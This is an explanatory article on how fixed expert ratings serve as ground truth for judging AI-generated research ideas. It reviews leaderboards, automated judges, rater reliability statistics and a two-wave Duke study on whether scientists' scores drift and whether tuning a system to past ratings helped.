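# Fixed human ratings as ground truth for judging AI systems, and the risk of overfitting to them

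## What is a human gold standard, and how is it used to judge AI-generated ideas?

An ideation system is an AI program that generates research ideas and usually also ranks or filters them. Most current ones run on large language models (LLMs). A user supplies a topic or a set of abstracts, and the system returns a proposal with a problem, a method and often a plan for experiments. To judge whether such proposals are good, developers ask scientists to rate a batch of ideas and from then on treat the ratings as the correct answers. Ratings used this way are called a gold standard. They are also a snapshot if they come from one group of people at one time.

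This is convenient, but it doesn't show why a score went up. The ideas may have improved, the system may have picked up quirks of those particular ratings, or the scientists may have become easier to please between rounds. Telling these explanations apart takes some vocabulary from measurement theory.

### Gold standard and ground truth

Ground truth is the true value of what one wants to measure. For a research idea, that would be its actual scientific worth, if it has a single one. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had produced them. They warn that the ground truth for any given item may be unknown or contested, so people substitute "gold labels", often from experts. They also point out that nobody would need to label anything if the ground truth for every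 item were known, which means a gold standard is always a substitute for it.

A stand-in can be judged on its reliability and its validity. It is reliable if repeating the measurement would give the same result, and valid if it measures the right thing. If all the reviewers on a panel mistake confident prose for good science, they will agree with one another this year and next year, so their ratings will be reliable but not valid.

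Research teams mostly check whether different raters agree. Agreement is easy to compute, and the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed felt they needed a high figure for outsiders to accept their labels, even though four of the ten conceded that agreement does not imply correctness. Test-retest reliability, meaning how closely the same rater's scores for the same item agree on two occasions, gets almost no attention. One interviewee reacted to the idea with "Like, check over your own work?" Harvey and colleagues cite a count showing that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, report it.

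Three kinds of validity matter when rating research ideas. Ratings have content validity if the criteria cover everything that scientific worth includes, and predictive validity if highly rated ideas go on to succeed. They lack discriminant validity if they follow something they should ignore, such as the length of the text.

### Why research ideas have no answer key

A judge can check a programming exercise by running the code to see whether it passes, and a translation by comparing it with a competent human version. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts both with research ideas, where a judge has to decide whether the problem matters, whether the approach is new and whether anyone could carry it out.

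Some benchmarks treat the paper that scientists went on to write as the right answer. Chen and colleagues object that this rewards a system for reconstructing a known idea, when a good alternative may look nothing like it. Their own data offer weak support for the objection. Systems whose proposals were more similar to the real paper did not rank higher with experts (the rank correlation was −0.04). The evidence is weak because the similarity software rated proposals about as similar to the real paper as to each other.

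Carrying out the ideas would settle more than rating them, but *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), which reports a two-wave experiment at Duke University where scientists rated the same idea twice, calls doing so for every candidate infeasible. Even after a project is finished, its value can take time to judge. According to *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026), novelty and clarity are often easy to judge straight away, while uptake by other researchers can take years to show. That leaves expert ratings, which are quick and cost little compared with an experiment, but which assess the proposal rather than what would happen if someone tried it.

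### Yardstick, check and target

Developers use expert ratings to compare systems, check an automated judge, and guide selection or training.

Ideation Arena is the largest recent example of using human ratings as a standard. It compares 24 systems. Fourteen are LLMs prompted directly, and the other ten are five research agents (programs that take an LLM through several rounds of drafting and criticism), each run on two base models. For each task, Chen and colleagues chose a published paper and gave every system only the titles and abstracts of the works that paper cites. The system had to propose a method without seeing the paper or searching for other material. An expert whose stated field matched the topic then read two proposals side by side, without knowing which systems had written them, and chose one of four verdicts: A wins, B wins, a tie, or both bad. The experts were 105 computer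 scientists, from PhD students to faculty and people in industry, and they made over 6,000 comparisons.

The wording of the criteria determines what the gold standard measures. Experts judged overall quality by which idea they would rather put time and resources into, with a view to a paper or project. Novelty meant a distinctive method with some substance, not just a collection of buzzwords. Feasibility meant that the experiments could be run with existing data and hardware. Significance meant how much the problem matters, and specificity meant concrete technical detail, such as a named loss function. These criteria are sensible, but the ratings record which ideas computer scientists would choose to work on, before anyone has worked on them.

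To turn the votes into a leaderboard, Chen and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength *s* and sets the chance that system A beats system B at

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable, counting a tie or a "both bad" verdict as half a win for each side. It then converts the strengths to Elo points, the unit used in chess ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a system 100 points ahead should win about 64 per cent of the time.

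GPT-5.1 came top on overall quality with 1,294 points. Next was an agent named AI-Researcher, running on the open model DeepSeek V3.2, with 1,277, and two Claude 4.5 models followed at about 1,221. DeepSeek V3.2 without any agent scored 1,100, so the AI-Researcher workflow seems to add 177 points, while the other four agents on the same model all scored below it. This is the sort of claim a yardstick exists to support: one design beats another, and the whole evidence for it is a set of votes. (The agents ran without their usual search tools, which may have hurt some more than others.)

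At least two experts judged each of 3,888 pairs, so their votes can be checked against each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was about 0.60 on every criterion. Raw agreement on overall quality was 56.8 per cent, with ties counted as half votes. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because correcting for chance normally lowers an agreement figure, and random guessing would produce about 50 per cent under that scoring. Chen and colleagues see meaningful consensus, but the raw figure suggests that one expert's vote on a single pair is a poor predictor of another's.

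The ranking is nevertheless stable. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the leaderboard 200 times, each time from a random half of the experts, and the average rank correlation with the original was 0.98. Every system took part in more than 430 comparisons, enough for random errors to mostly cancel out. But resampling can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares, because each half comes from the same people in the same period. Of the 105 experts, 81 listed large language models among their research interests, and a panel of roboticists might have ranked the systems differently.

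The length of a proposal may also sway the experts. When comparing systems of similar strength, they preferred the longer proposal 55.8 per cent of the time on overall quality. A leaderboard adjusted for length correlates highly with the original, at 0.84, but some systems could still change places. This raises a concern about discriminant validity but doesn't prove that it failed, because longer proposals may simply contain more of what a reader needs. Chen and colleagues call the rankings a "controlled snapshot" because the AI systems will change, and the same caution applies to the experts.

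Votes from 105 experts are expensive, so many developers use an automated judge, a model that scores outputs in place of human raters. They then use human ratings to check the judge, as Chen and colleagues also did with their votes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, built their judge around peer review. They collected 11,164 papers from ICLR 2024, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024, all major machine-learning conferences, along with reviewers' scores from the public site OpenReview. An LLM summarizes each paper's aim, main advance, methods and experiments. It summarizes a new idea in the same way, and the judge then compares the idea with related papers one at a time, adjusting the idea's score after each comparison until it settles.

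Reviewers at the three conferences did not score alike. On a common scale from 0 to 5, the average overall rating was 2.740 at ICLR 2024 and 2.918 at NeurIPS 2024, against 2.825 for the whole collection. Wang and colleagues therefore "debias" every score:

debiased score = original score − conference average + overall average

A paper with a 3.0 from ICLR 2024 rises to 3.085, and one with a 3.0 from NeurIPS 2024 falls to 2.907. The correction is right if the gap came from the reviewers. If the NeurIPS papers in the collection were better on average, it removes a real difference, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is the case. The correction is also made separately for each conference, so it doesn't remove differences between fields within a conference, which the audit *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) gives reason to expect.

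Wang and colleagues then tested how well LLMs match these scores. Given 269 pairs of papers on similar themes, GPT-5 picked the one with the higher debiased rating 82 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 51 per cent, no better than chance, and 71 per cent after training on pairs from the collection. Since the papers and reviews are public, GPT-5 may have been trained on some of them. A second check is more informative because it used fresh judgments from several PhD-level AI researchers on 100 pairs. The automated judge agreed with them on 71 per cent of pairs for overall rating, 79 per cent for contribution and 73 per cent for soundness. With only 100 pairs, each of these figures could be off by eight or nine points.

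Wang and colleagues end by suggesting that their judge could supply the reward signal for training idea generators. The human ratings would then become a target for the generator as well as a check on its ideas. *AlphaResearch* (2025), a system for discovering algorithms, already uses ratings to steer its output. Its developers trained a reward model, a model whose scores steer another system, on all ICLR peer reviews from 2017 to 2024. On ICLR 2025 submissions it had not seen, the reward model told good ideas from bad with 72 per cent accuracy, taking the conference's scores as correct. AlphaResearch uses the model to filter the ideas it generates, with the cut-off at the midpoint between ICLR's acceptance and rejection scores. Mistakes in the model's scores therefore change which ideas survive, instead of only misleading people who read the results. The 72 per cent figure also comes from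 papers that humans submitted, which may not resemble what the generator produces.

### What goes into a single rating

A simple equation keeps apart the things that can move a score:

rating = quality of the idea + rater's leniency + shift at that date + noise

Quality is a property of the idea. Leniency is one rater's habit of scoring higher or lower than colleagues do. The shift is a change in scoring that raters share at a given date, for instance because a whole field has grown more forgiving. Noise is everything else that affects the score, such as tiredness or a misread sentence. It has no consistent direction and would be different on another day.

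Suppose an average rater gives an idea 6 out of 10 in January. Each example below, using invented numbers, changes one term and raises the score to 7.

| What changed | Quality | Leniency | Shift | Noise | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The system produced a better idea | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A more generous colleague rated it | 6 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Everyone's standards had eased by June | 6 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 7 |
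| The rater happened to be in a good mood | 6 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 7 |

Nobody can tell from the 7 alone which of these happened. Averaging ratings from many people reduces the noise, and also the effect of leniency if the panel is a fair mix. It doesn't remove the shift, because everybody rating in June shares it.

Pairwise comparison deals with the shift in another way. One person judges both ideas in one sitting, so leniency and shift are equal on both sides and drop out when one subtracts:

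rating of A − rating of B = quality of A − quality of B + noise

This is a strength of Ideation Arena's design, but such votes only show how systems compare with each other. If all 24 systems improved by the same amount, the leaderboard would not change.

Peer review gives some idea of how large these terms are. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted a similar equation to reviews from the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which used a ten-point scale. They split each score into the paper's "objective" quality, the reviewer's offset (the leniency term above) and a subjective part. The variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for the subjective part, which give standard deviations of about 1.1, 0.5 and 1.1 points. One reviewer's personal opinion therefore affected the score about as much as the paper's quality did.

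In those numbers, "objective" means whatever the reviewers had in common, so a fashion they all followed in 2014 would count as quality. The subjective part mixes a reviewer's settled opinion of a paper with passing noise, because each reviewer scored each paper once. Only a second rating by the same person could separate the two. How much leniency varies depends on who does the rating. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), where people scored the quality of reviews, the variance in leniency was 0.78 times the variance in quality when the raters were authors, and roughly 0.45 times for other kinds of rater. The same ratio was 0.19 for the NeurIPS papers of 2014.

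The equation also treats quality as one number, but raters combine several criteria and may change how much each one counts. Suppose one idea scores 8 for originality and 4 for feasibility, and another scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, both earn a 6. If originality counts for three quarters, the first earns a 7 and the second a 5, although their marks on each criterion are the same. A change of weights can therefore reorder ideas, which a shared shift never does, and pairwise comparison does not protect against it. Both are forms of drift, a consistent change over time in how raters score unchanged items, whether in overall level or in the weight of each criterion.

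The weight raters give to different qualities when they judge originality can shift for slight reasons. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had 72 people with science or engineering training rate the originality of solutions to design problems. About half of them first saw three solved examples with scores attached. In that group, originality scores followed remoteness, meaning distance from everyday ideas, significantly less closely than in the other group. The gold standard, which Laverghetta and colleagues call "ground truth", consisted of scores from at least three other expert raters per solution. The examples did not make raters noticeably more accurate by this standard, since their scores correlated with it at 0.47 with examples and 0.44 without. The result shows that the meaning of "original" can depend on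 what a rater has just seen, but the study compared two separate groups, so it doesn't show any individual changing over time.

### Measuring whether ratings repeat

Medicine has long needed to know whether a patient has changed or the instrument has wobbled, and studies of expert ratings borrow its statistics. The most common is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. *Cross-cultural validation and reliability of the Leicester Cough Questionnaire*, a Danish study of a patient survey, defines it as the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between the subjects:

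ICC = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

An ICC of 1 means that a repeat measurement reproduces the scores exactly, and one near 0 means that the scores are almost all noise. Studies label the values in between differently, so it is safer to look at the number than the label. The Danish study calls anything from 0.60 to 0.74 good, while *Test–Retest Reliability and Correlates of Vertebral Bone Marrow Lipid Composition by Lipidomics* calls anything from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate.

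The same ratio can measure agreement between raters. With Cortes and Lawrence's variances, the ratio for a single NeurIPS reviewer is 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or about 0.46. Averaging three reviewers cuts the error variance to a third and raises the ratio to about 0.72.

An ICC has no units, so it can't say how many points of a score to disbelieve. The standard error of measurement does that:

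standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − ICC)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, their typical distance from the average. Say that ratings on a ten-point scale have an SD of 2 and an ICC of 0.64. The standard error is then 2 × √0.36, or 1.2 points. When the same person rates the same idea again, both scores carry an error of that size, and the error in their difference is larger by a factor of √2. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the limit that noise alone would stay within 95 per cent of the time:

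smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

In the example this comes to 3.3 points, so a scientist who gives an idea a 5 in March and an 8 in May may not have changed her mind.

The ICC also depends on how much the ideas differ in quality. In the example, the true variance is 2.56 and the error variance is 1.44. If the same raters scored ideas that differed only half as much in quality, the true variance would fall to 0.64 and the ICC would drop from 0.64 to 0.31, even though the raters were just as careful. Ideation systems tend to show experts only their best candidates, which narrows the range of quality. The ICC also has several versions. The two medical studies used an "absolute agreement" version, which counts a uniform rise in scores between the two occasions as error, whereas a "consistency" version ignores it.

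For scales with only a few steps, such as 1 to 4, researchers often report weighted kappa instead. It measures agreement beyond chance and penalises a three-step disagreement more than a one-step disagreement.

The smallest detectable change applies to one person's score, and an average over many people varies much less. If 64 scientists, each with the same error of 1.2 points, rate an idea twice, noise should change their average by no more than about 0.4 points 95% of the time. So a half-point shift in the group's average can be clear even when every individual's change is well within the range of noise.

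## Do scientists give the same idea the same rating twice?

Individual scientists often rate the same idea differently the second time, even when only a few weeks separate the two ratings. The main evidence is the Duke experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which researchers scored one unchanged idea twice and their scores changed a good deal. Zhang and colleagues first reported that scores also shifted consistently upward, but the figures in their revised paper no longer establish that.

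### How the experiment worked

The revised version covers 63 researchers in six departments, from mechanical engineering to sociology. Zhang and colleagues looked for faculty with a recent paper that others had cited, and recruited postdocs, graduate students and research staff from their labs. According to the first version, 95 people answered the first survey and received the second, so about a third dropped out.

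Each survey took 20 to 30 minutes and presented seven ideas in random order. Six came from an AI system, and the seventh, the control idea, was an LLM's summary of a published paper close to the rater's field but written by other people. All seven followed the same template, so raters couldn't identify the human idea by its layout. The AI ideas changed between the two waves, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the system to the first set of ratings, but the control idea stayed the same. Nobody told the raters that they would see it again. The median gap between the surveys was 23 days, so this tests whether ratings stay the same over weeks rather than years.

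Raters scored each idea on eight dimensions. Zhang and colleagues took these from a 2006 scheme whose worked examples were about restaurants and tourism, and had an LLM write new examples about science. Originality is how rare and ingenious an idea is, and paradigm relatedness is how far it departs from a field's usual concepts and methods. Acceptability concerns laws and social norms, and implementability concerns cost and difficulty. An idea is applicable if it addresses the stated problem, and effective if it would solve it. Implicational explicitness is whether the proposal states what its actions should lead to, and clarity concerns only the wording. Raters scored implicational explicitness and clarity on three-point scales and the other six dimensions on four-point scales. They also gave each idea an overall quality score from 0 to 10.

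### How far individual scores moved

In the revised version, the two overall scores for the control idea have an ICC of 0.586. About 59 per cent of the variance in scores was therefore stable from one survey to the next, and the rest was error. The standard error of measurement is 1.585 points. Putting both numbers into the formula for the standard error gives the spread of the scores:

1.585 = SD × √(1 − 0.586) = SD × 0.643, so SD ≈ 2.46

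The smallest detectable change for one person's rating is then:

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

That is close to half the scale. If a scientist gave the control idea a 6 in the first survey and a 2 or a 10 in the second, noise alone might explain the difference.

Errors of this size matter when developers use ratings to choose between ideas. Suppose a rater's settled opinion is that idea A deserves one point more than idea B, and she scores each of them once. The error in the difference between her two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.585, or 2.24 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, she will score idea B higher about one time in three.

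Even the ICC of 0.586 probably overstates the ratings' reliability. Raters from different labs had different control ideas, and the ICC compares one rater's pair of scores with another's. A lenient rater scores high both times, and the calculation counts that leniency as true variance, along with any real difference between the ideas. The ICC therefore measures how well scientists reproduce their own scores, not how well they would reproduce a ranking of ideas, which a rater's leniency would not make more consistent.

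For the eight dimensions, Zhang and colleagues used weighted kappa, which ranged from 0.28 for clarity to 0.63 for acceptability. Clarity had the lowest kappa even though judging wording requires no prediction. One likely reason is that a single LLM wrote all the control summaries to the same template, so they may have differed very little in clarity, which would lower kappa just as it lowers an ICC.

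### Did the scientists become more generous?

The control idea's rating rose by 0.44 points on average in the second survey. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true average changes that fit the data, runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The P value is 0.121, meaning that a change at least this large would occur about one time in eight if the true average change were zero.

The interval is wide because individual scores are noisy. Each person's change has a standard deviation of about 2.24 points, as worked out above. Averaging over 63 people divides this by √63, giving a standard error of 0.28, so the interval extends two standard errors, or about 0.56, on either side of the estimate. It may need to be wider still, because the calculation treats everyone's answers as independent, but everyone in a lab received the survey designed for its head, so colleagues rated the same control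 idea.

In the first version, Zhang and colleagues made the stronger claim that ratings of the same idea "systematically drift over time". The two versions compare as follows.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 57 of 60 | 63 of 63 |
| Average change in the control idea | +0.61 | +0.44 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.19 to 1.04 | −0.12 to 1.01 |
| P value | 0.005 | 0.121 |
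| ICC | 0.721 | 0.586 |
| Standard error of measurement | 1.124 | 1.585 |
| Smallest detectable individual change | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Kappa for clarity | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Kappa for acceptability | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Zhang and colleagues excluded three people from the first analysis because their scores for the control idea had changed by an extreme amount. They took the range covering the middle half of all the changes and excluded anyone whose change fell more than 1.5 times its width beyond either end. This rule is commonly used to screen out careless survey answers, and in bell-shaped data it would remove about one person in 140. It is a problem here because it excludes people based on the quantity under study. Removing those who changed most makes the remaining ratings look more repeatable and narrows the interval around the average change. With the spread left after the exclusions, even a rise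 of 0.44 points among 63 people would have given a P value of about 0.03.

Some of the three may well have been careless. But a big change in ratings could also come from a change of mind, so excluding any of them would ideally require a separate sign of inattention.

In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues kept every participant and reported eight ways of treating outliers, only one of which gives a P value below 0.05. The rule from the first version now gives a rise of 0.31 points with P = 0.226, so it no longer reproduces the original result. The revised sample has three more participants, and since the cut-offs depend on everyone's scores, adding people can also change who gets excluded.

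The finding of low reliability still holds because it depends on how far scores move, in either direction. By a standard approximation, an ICC of 0.586 from 63 people has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.40 to 0.73, and the interval in the first version was 0.56 to 0.83 for its more favourable sample. Both intervals are well below the values needed to rely on a single person's rating. A consistent rise is harder to establish, because the increases must outweigh the decreases. With this much noise, a study would need about 200 raters to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true average rise of 0.44 points.

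The revised result doesn't show that standards stayed the same either, because a rise of a whole point is still just compatible with the data. If scores did rise, a change in standards may not have been the cause. Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't rule out familiarity, since raters may have liked an idea more because they partly remembered it. In the first version, they checked whether the score depended on the idea's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the time of day or the number of days between surveys. None had a significant effect, but with 57 people the estimates are imprecise.

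The dimension scores in the first version already gave reason to doubt the rise in overall quality. The typical change was zero on all eight dimensions, and no P value was below 0.6 after correction for multiple testing. But this is only weak evidence against a rise. Overall quality rose by 0.61 points on its long scale, which corresponds to less than a fifth of a step on a four-step scale, and scales that coarse could easily miss such a small change.

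A side study in the revised version does not rely on a single control idea. In it, 24 people rated every idea a second time, and their scores rose by 0.13 points on average, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.51. The interval is narrower than in the main study, even though the group is much smaller, because a person's average over several ideas varies less than their score for one. It includes zero and the revised estimate of 0.44, but not the first version's estimate of 0.61. The two studies measured slightly different things, since the main study followed a single human-written idea and the side study followed a whole set made up mostly of AI ideas. If scores generally rise over a few weeks, the rise is probably no more than half a point.

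### Did the criteria keep their weights?

A rater can change what she rewards even if the general level of her scores stays the same. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts overall quality from the eight dimension scores, using all seven ideas in both waves. A dimension's weight is the change in overall quality, in points, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise on that dimension. They let each weight differ between the waves and tested whether it did.

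In the first version, effectiveness had the largest weight at 0.583, followed by clarity at 0.542 and originality at 0.525. Paradigm relatedness had almost no weight, so scientists didn't seem to care much whether an idea broke with convention once they had judged its other qualities. No weight changed significantly from one wave to the next (the smallest P value was 0.212 after correction for the eight tests), and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the structure of the scientists' judgment had stayed stable.

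That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A non-significant result can mean that the weights didn't change or that the study was too small to detect a change. The weight for effectiveness has a standard error of 0.088. If the second-wave weight is about as uncertain, the difference between the two has a standard error of at least √2 × 0.088, or 0.12. The weight would then have to change by about 0.24, roughly two fifths of its size, before a single test was likely to detect it, and by more after correcting for eight tests. To demonstrate stability, one would decide beforehand what size of change is too small to matter, say a tenth of a weight, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin.

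Another difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues standardised each dimension separately within each wave, subtracting that wave's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If every rater had become more easily impressed and given one more point for originality in the second wave, the average would also have risen by one point, and the standardised scores would have been the same. The test therefore cannot detect such a change in what counts as "original".

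Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide a real change in how much originality counts. Suppose one point of originality is worth half a point of overall quality in the first wave, and the originality scores have a standard deviation of 1. The standardized weight is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the second wave, one point of originality is worth a whole point of overall quality, but the standard deviation of the originality scores is only 0.5. The standardized weight is still 0.5, although originality now counts for twice as much. The standardized weight can also change when only the spread of scores differs. The six AI ideas in the second wave were a new selection, so the spread could easily have changed.

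Finally, the model estimates one set of weights for the whole group. If one scientist comes to care more about originality and another less, the average may not change. The test does make it unlikely that most of the raters replaced one major criterion with another within a few weeks, but smaller changes, or changes in individual raters, remain possible.

### How consistent are raters in other tasks?

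Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on human ratings report test-retest figures, which is still very rare. The count that Harvey and colleagues cite, 56 papers among more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology (0.07 per cent), appears to come from *Consistency is Key* by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025). They searched the archive for studies in which the same person labelled the same items again, a review that a 2023 version of the paper already described. The percentage makes the practice look slightly rarer than it is, because many papers in the archive involve no human labels.

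Abercrombie and colleagues also ran repeat experiments on four language tasks, and annotators contradicted themselves around 25 per cent of the time. How bad that is depends on the number of labels. With two equally common labels, guessing would produce a contradiction half the time, so a rate of 25 per cent would correspond to a kappa of 0.5, well within the range that Zhang and colleagues found for their eight dimensions.

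A study with a longer gap found a similar result. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 Estonian texts on a scale from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. One annotator's new scores correlated with her old ones at 0.579 and the other's at 0.419. Both recognised some of the texts, but neither remembered her earlier scores, so they weren't simply repeating or avoiding them.

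The annotators would probably have matched their own earlier scores more closely on ordinary texts. Gailit and colleagues picked 220 of the 250 texts because one annotator's first score was more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Disagreements that large often involve a fluke score, which the annotator is unlikely to repeat. On the other 30 texts, added as a control, most scores changed by no more than 25 points. The selection also helps explain why the two annotators agreed with each other in the second round (0.678) more than either agreed with her own first scores. The texts had been selected for disagreement in the first scores, not the second, and the same two annotators' first scores had correlated at 0.627 on the full set of 1,000 texts.

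Some of the noise in the Estonian study may come from the order in which annotators read the texts. One annotator said that after a run of very subjective texts, she may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so scored the next text lower than she otherwise would have. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such effects would look like unexplained disagreement in the data.

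Other tasks produce much steadier ratings. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators scored the main sections of 50 research articles twice. The rank correlation between the two rounds was at least 0.8 for 42 of the articles, and the top-scoring section stayed the same for 74 per cent of them. Each annotator compared sections of the same article, so a generous mood would raise all the scores together without changing their order, just as it wouldn't affect a pairwise comparison.

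Raters were most consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how alike the answers of different AI models are. Eight annotators rated pairs of answers for similarity from 1 to 5. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, with left and right swapped and at least 12 other items in between. Across the 24 repeats, the score was the same 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for similarity of form and 19 times for similarity of meaning. No score changed by more than one point.

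The average change in overall similarity was 0.33 points, or about 8 per cent of the scale's range. If the changes at Duke follow a bell curve, they averaged roughly 13 to 18 per cent of the range, depending on the version. With only 24 repeats, the true rate of identical answers in the similarity task could be anywhere from about 45 to 84 per cent, but its raters still look more consistent than the scientists.

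Several differences between the tasks could account for this. Qiu and colleagues repeated items within a single session, when annotators might still remember their answers or at least be in the same frame of mind. Their scale has five points, so a slight change of opinion often doesn't change the score. The annotators also had both answers in front of them, while someone rating a research idea has to imagine what would happen if a lab pursued it. Zhang and colleagues cite Abercrombie's work for the view that people are less consistent on harder tasks. These studies fit that view, but they differ in too many other ways to show that difficulty is the cause.

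The similarity study also illustrates why agreement between people can't stand in for test-retest reliability. Different annotators agreed rather poorly about meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, although each of them repeated her own scores most of the time. They seem to have held fairly settled but different views of what makes two texts mean the same thing. Averaging ratings from a larger panel would smooth out these differences, but having one person rate twice would not, because she would bring the same view both times.

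Qiu and colleagues included a check that would have helped with the exclusions at Duke, because it can expose careless raters without penalising those who changed their minds. Each annotator received two pairs of identical answers, which anyone paying attention should give the top score. The annotators did so in 46 of 48 cases, and the other two scores were one point short.

A rating can also change because the rater has learned something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels that people gave to the same texts before and after a period of annotation work, and treats the differences as a question of growing competence. An ICC counts a change due to learning as error, just as it does a change due to inattention.

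Automated judges are far more consistent than people when they rate the same text again. When Gailit and colleagues had GPT-5 rate their 1,000 texts three times, the runs correlated at about 0.98, although the scores for 146 texts still varied by more than 10 points. In *From Citations to Contributions*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also more consistent over two rounds than the human annotators, but the paper warns against treating this consistency as a sign of accuracy. A model can make the same mistake every time. For example, GPT-5 tended to rate news stories full of quotations as subjective, while the human annotators set the quotations aside and considered the story's purpose.

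Repeating items takes time and money, and Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, adds that a longer task makes raters more careless and tired. He instead measures consistency from comparisons made in a single session. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A, so the share of triples without such a contradiction measures a rater's consistency. If raters may declare ties, guessing gives a consistent triple 48 per cent of the time, and Amidei corrects for this with a kappa statistic. A rater who is consistent on 90 per cent of triples would score (0.90 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.81.

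As Amidei acknowledges, the method assumes that the rater applies one fixed criterion throughout. This is a weakness for research ideas, because with a criterion as broad as overall quality, a careful rater may prefer A to B for originality and C to A for feasibility. The method also can't reveal drift, because all the comparisons come from the same sitting.

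## Did tuning an AI system to past ratings produce better ideas?

The Duke experiment doesn't settle whether tuning helped. After Zhang and colleagues tuned their ideation system to the first survey's ratings, scientists scored its new selection of ideas 0.29 points higher on the 0-to-10 scale. But the control idea's score rose by 0.44 points over the same weeks, and subtracting that rise left no gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning to ratings from a single point in time brings only temporary improvement. The corrected figure is too imprecise to support this conclusion, and it depends on an assumption that some of the study's own results are evidence against.

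### How the system chose its ideas

The generator, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, wrote 100 ideas for each faculty member, each based on a pair of papers. Each pair combined the faculty member's most recent suitable article with a highly cited paper meant as inspiration. The inspiring paper came from the same department in 50 pairs and from a different one in the other 50. The prompt specified that ideas should be groundbreaking but feasible, and included sonar, which borrows from the echolocation of bats and dolphins, as an example.

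An automated judge then scored all 100 ideas. For each one, an LLM wrote five search queries, and the system collected related papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The judge had those papers in its prompt and used the same eight dimensions and instructions as the scientists. Each score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If it gave a 60 per cent probability to a 3 and 40 per cent to a 4, the idea received 3.4, which helps to separate ideas that would otherwise tie.

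The judge added up the eight scores using weights that Zhang and colleagues had set in advance:

| Dimension | Preset weight |
|---|---|
| Originality | 0.25 |
| Paradigm relatedness | 0.25 |
| Effectiveness | 0.15 |
| Implementability | 0.10 |
| Applicability | 0.10 |
| Acceptability | 0.05 |
| Implicational explicitness | 0.05 |
| Clarity | 0.05 |

The three best same-department ideas and the three best cross-department ideas went into the first survey.

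These weights left plenty of room for improvement. A quarter of the total went to paradigm relatedness, which had almost no influence on the scientists' overall ratings. A much larger survey also suggests that scientists care less about novelty than the preset weights imply. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. Their willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how likely it seemed to be true as on its novelty.

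After the first survey, Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the judge using the ratings of 41 faculty members. For each dimension, they fitted a straight line that converts the judge's scores into the scores scientists gave:

calibrated score = a + b × judge's score

They then used ridge regression to predict overall quality from the eight calibrated scores:

overall quality = c + w₁ × calibrated score₁ + … + w₈ × calibrated score₈

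Ridge regression is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights to keep it from overfitting a small dataset. Zhang and colleagues held back a fifth of the ideas and used them to choose the size of the penalty. The recalibrated judge reviewed the same 100 ideas again and picked three of each kind for the second survey.

### How much did the recalibration change?

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the new judge still computes a weighted sum of the same eight scores. Each score's new weight is w × b, and the added constant is the same for every idea, so it can't affect the ranking. Tuning therefore replaced eight preset weights with eight fitted ones, but didn't change the generator or the judge's underlying scores. If the judge rated an impractical idea as practical before tuning, it gave the idea the same rating afterward, and only the weight on that rating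 changed.

This kind of judge also can't learn about qualities missing from its list. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more eager to adopt hypotheses resembling their own, even after accounting for their ratings of each one. None of the eight dimensions at Duke measures resemblance to the rater's own work.

On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both surveys. Each judge picked three ideas from each of two separate lists of 50, so the average would have been only 0.36 if the old and new rankings had been unrelated. The judges may have agreed this much partly because new weights change a ranking less when the criteria rise and fall together. In Ideation Arena, where Chen and colleagues had experts compare 24 systems, ratings on the different criteria correlated at more than 0.95. But that figure is for whole systems, and the correlation could easily be lower for single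 ideas.

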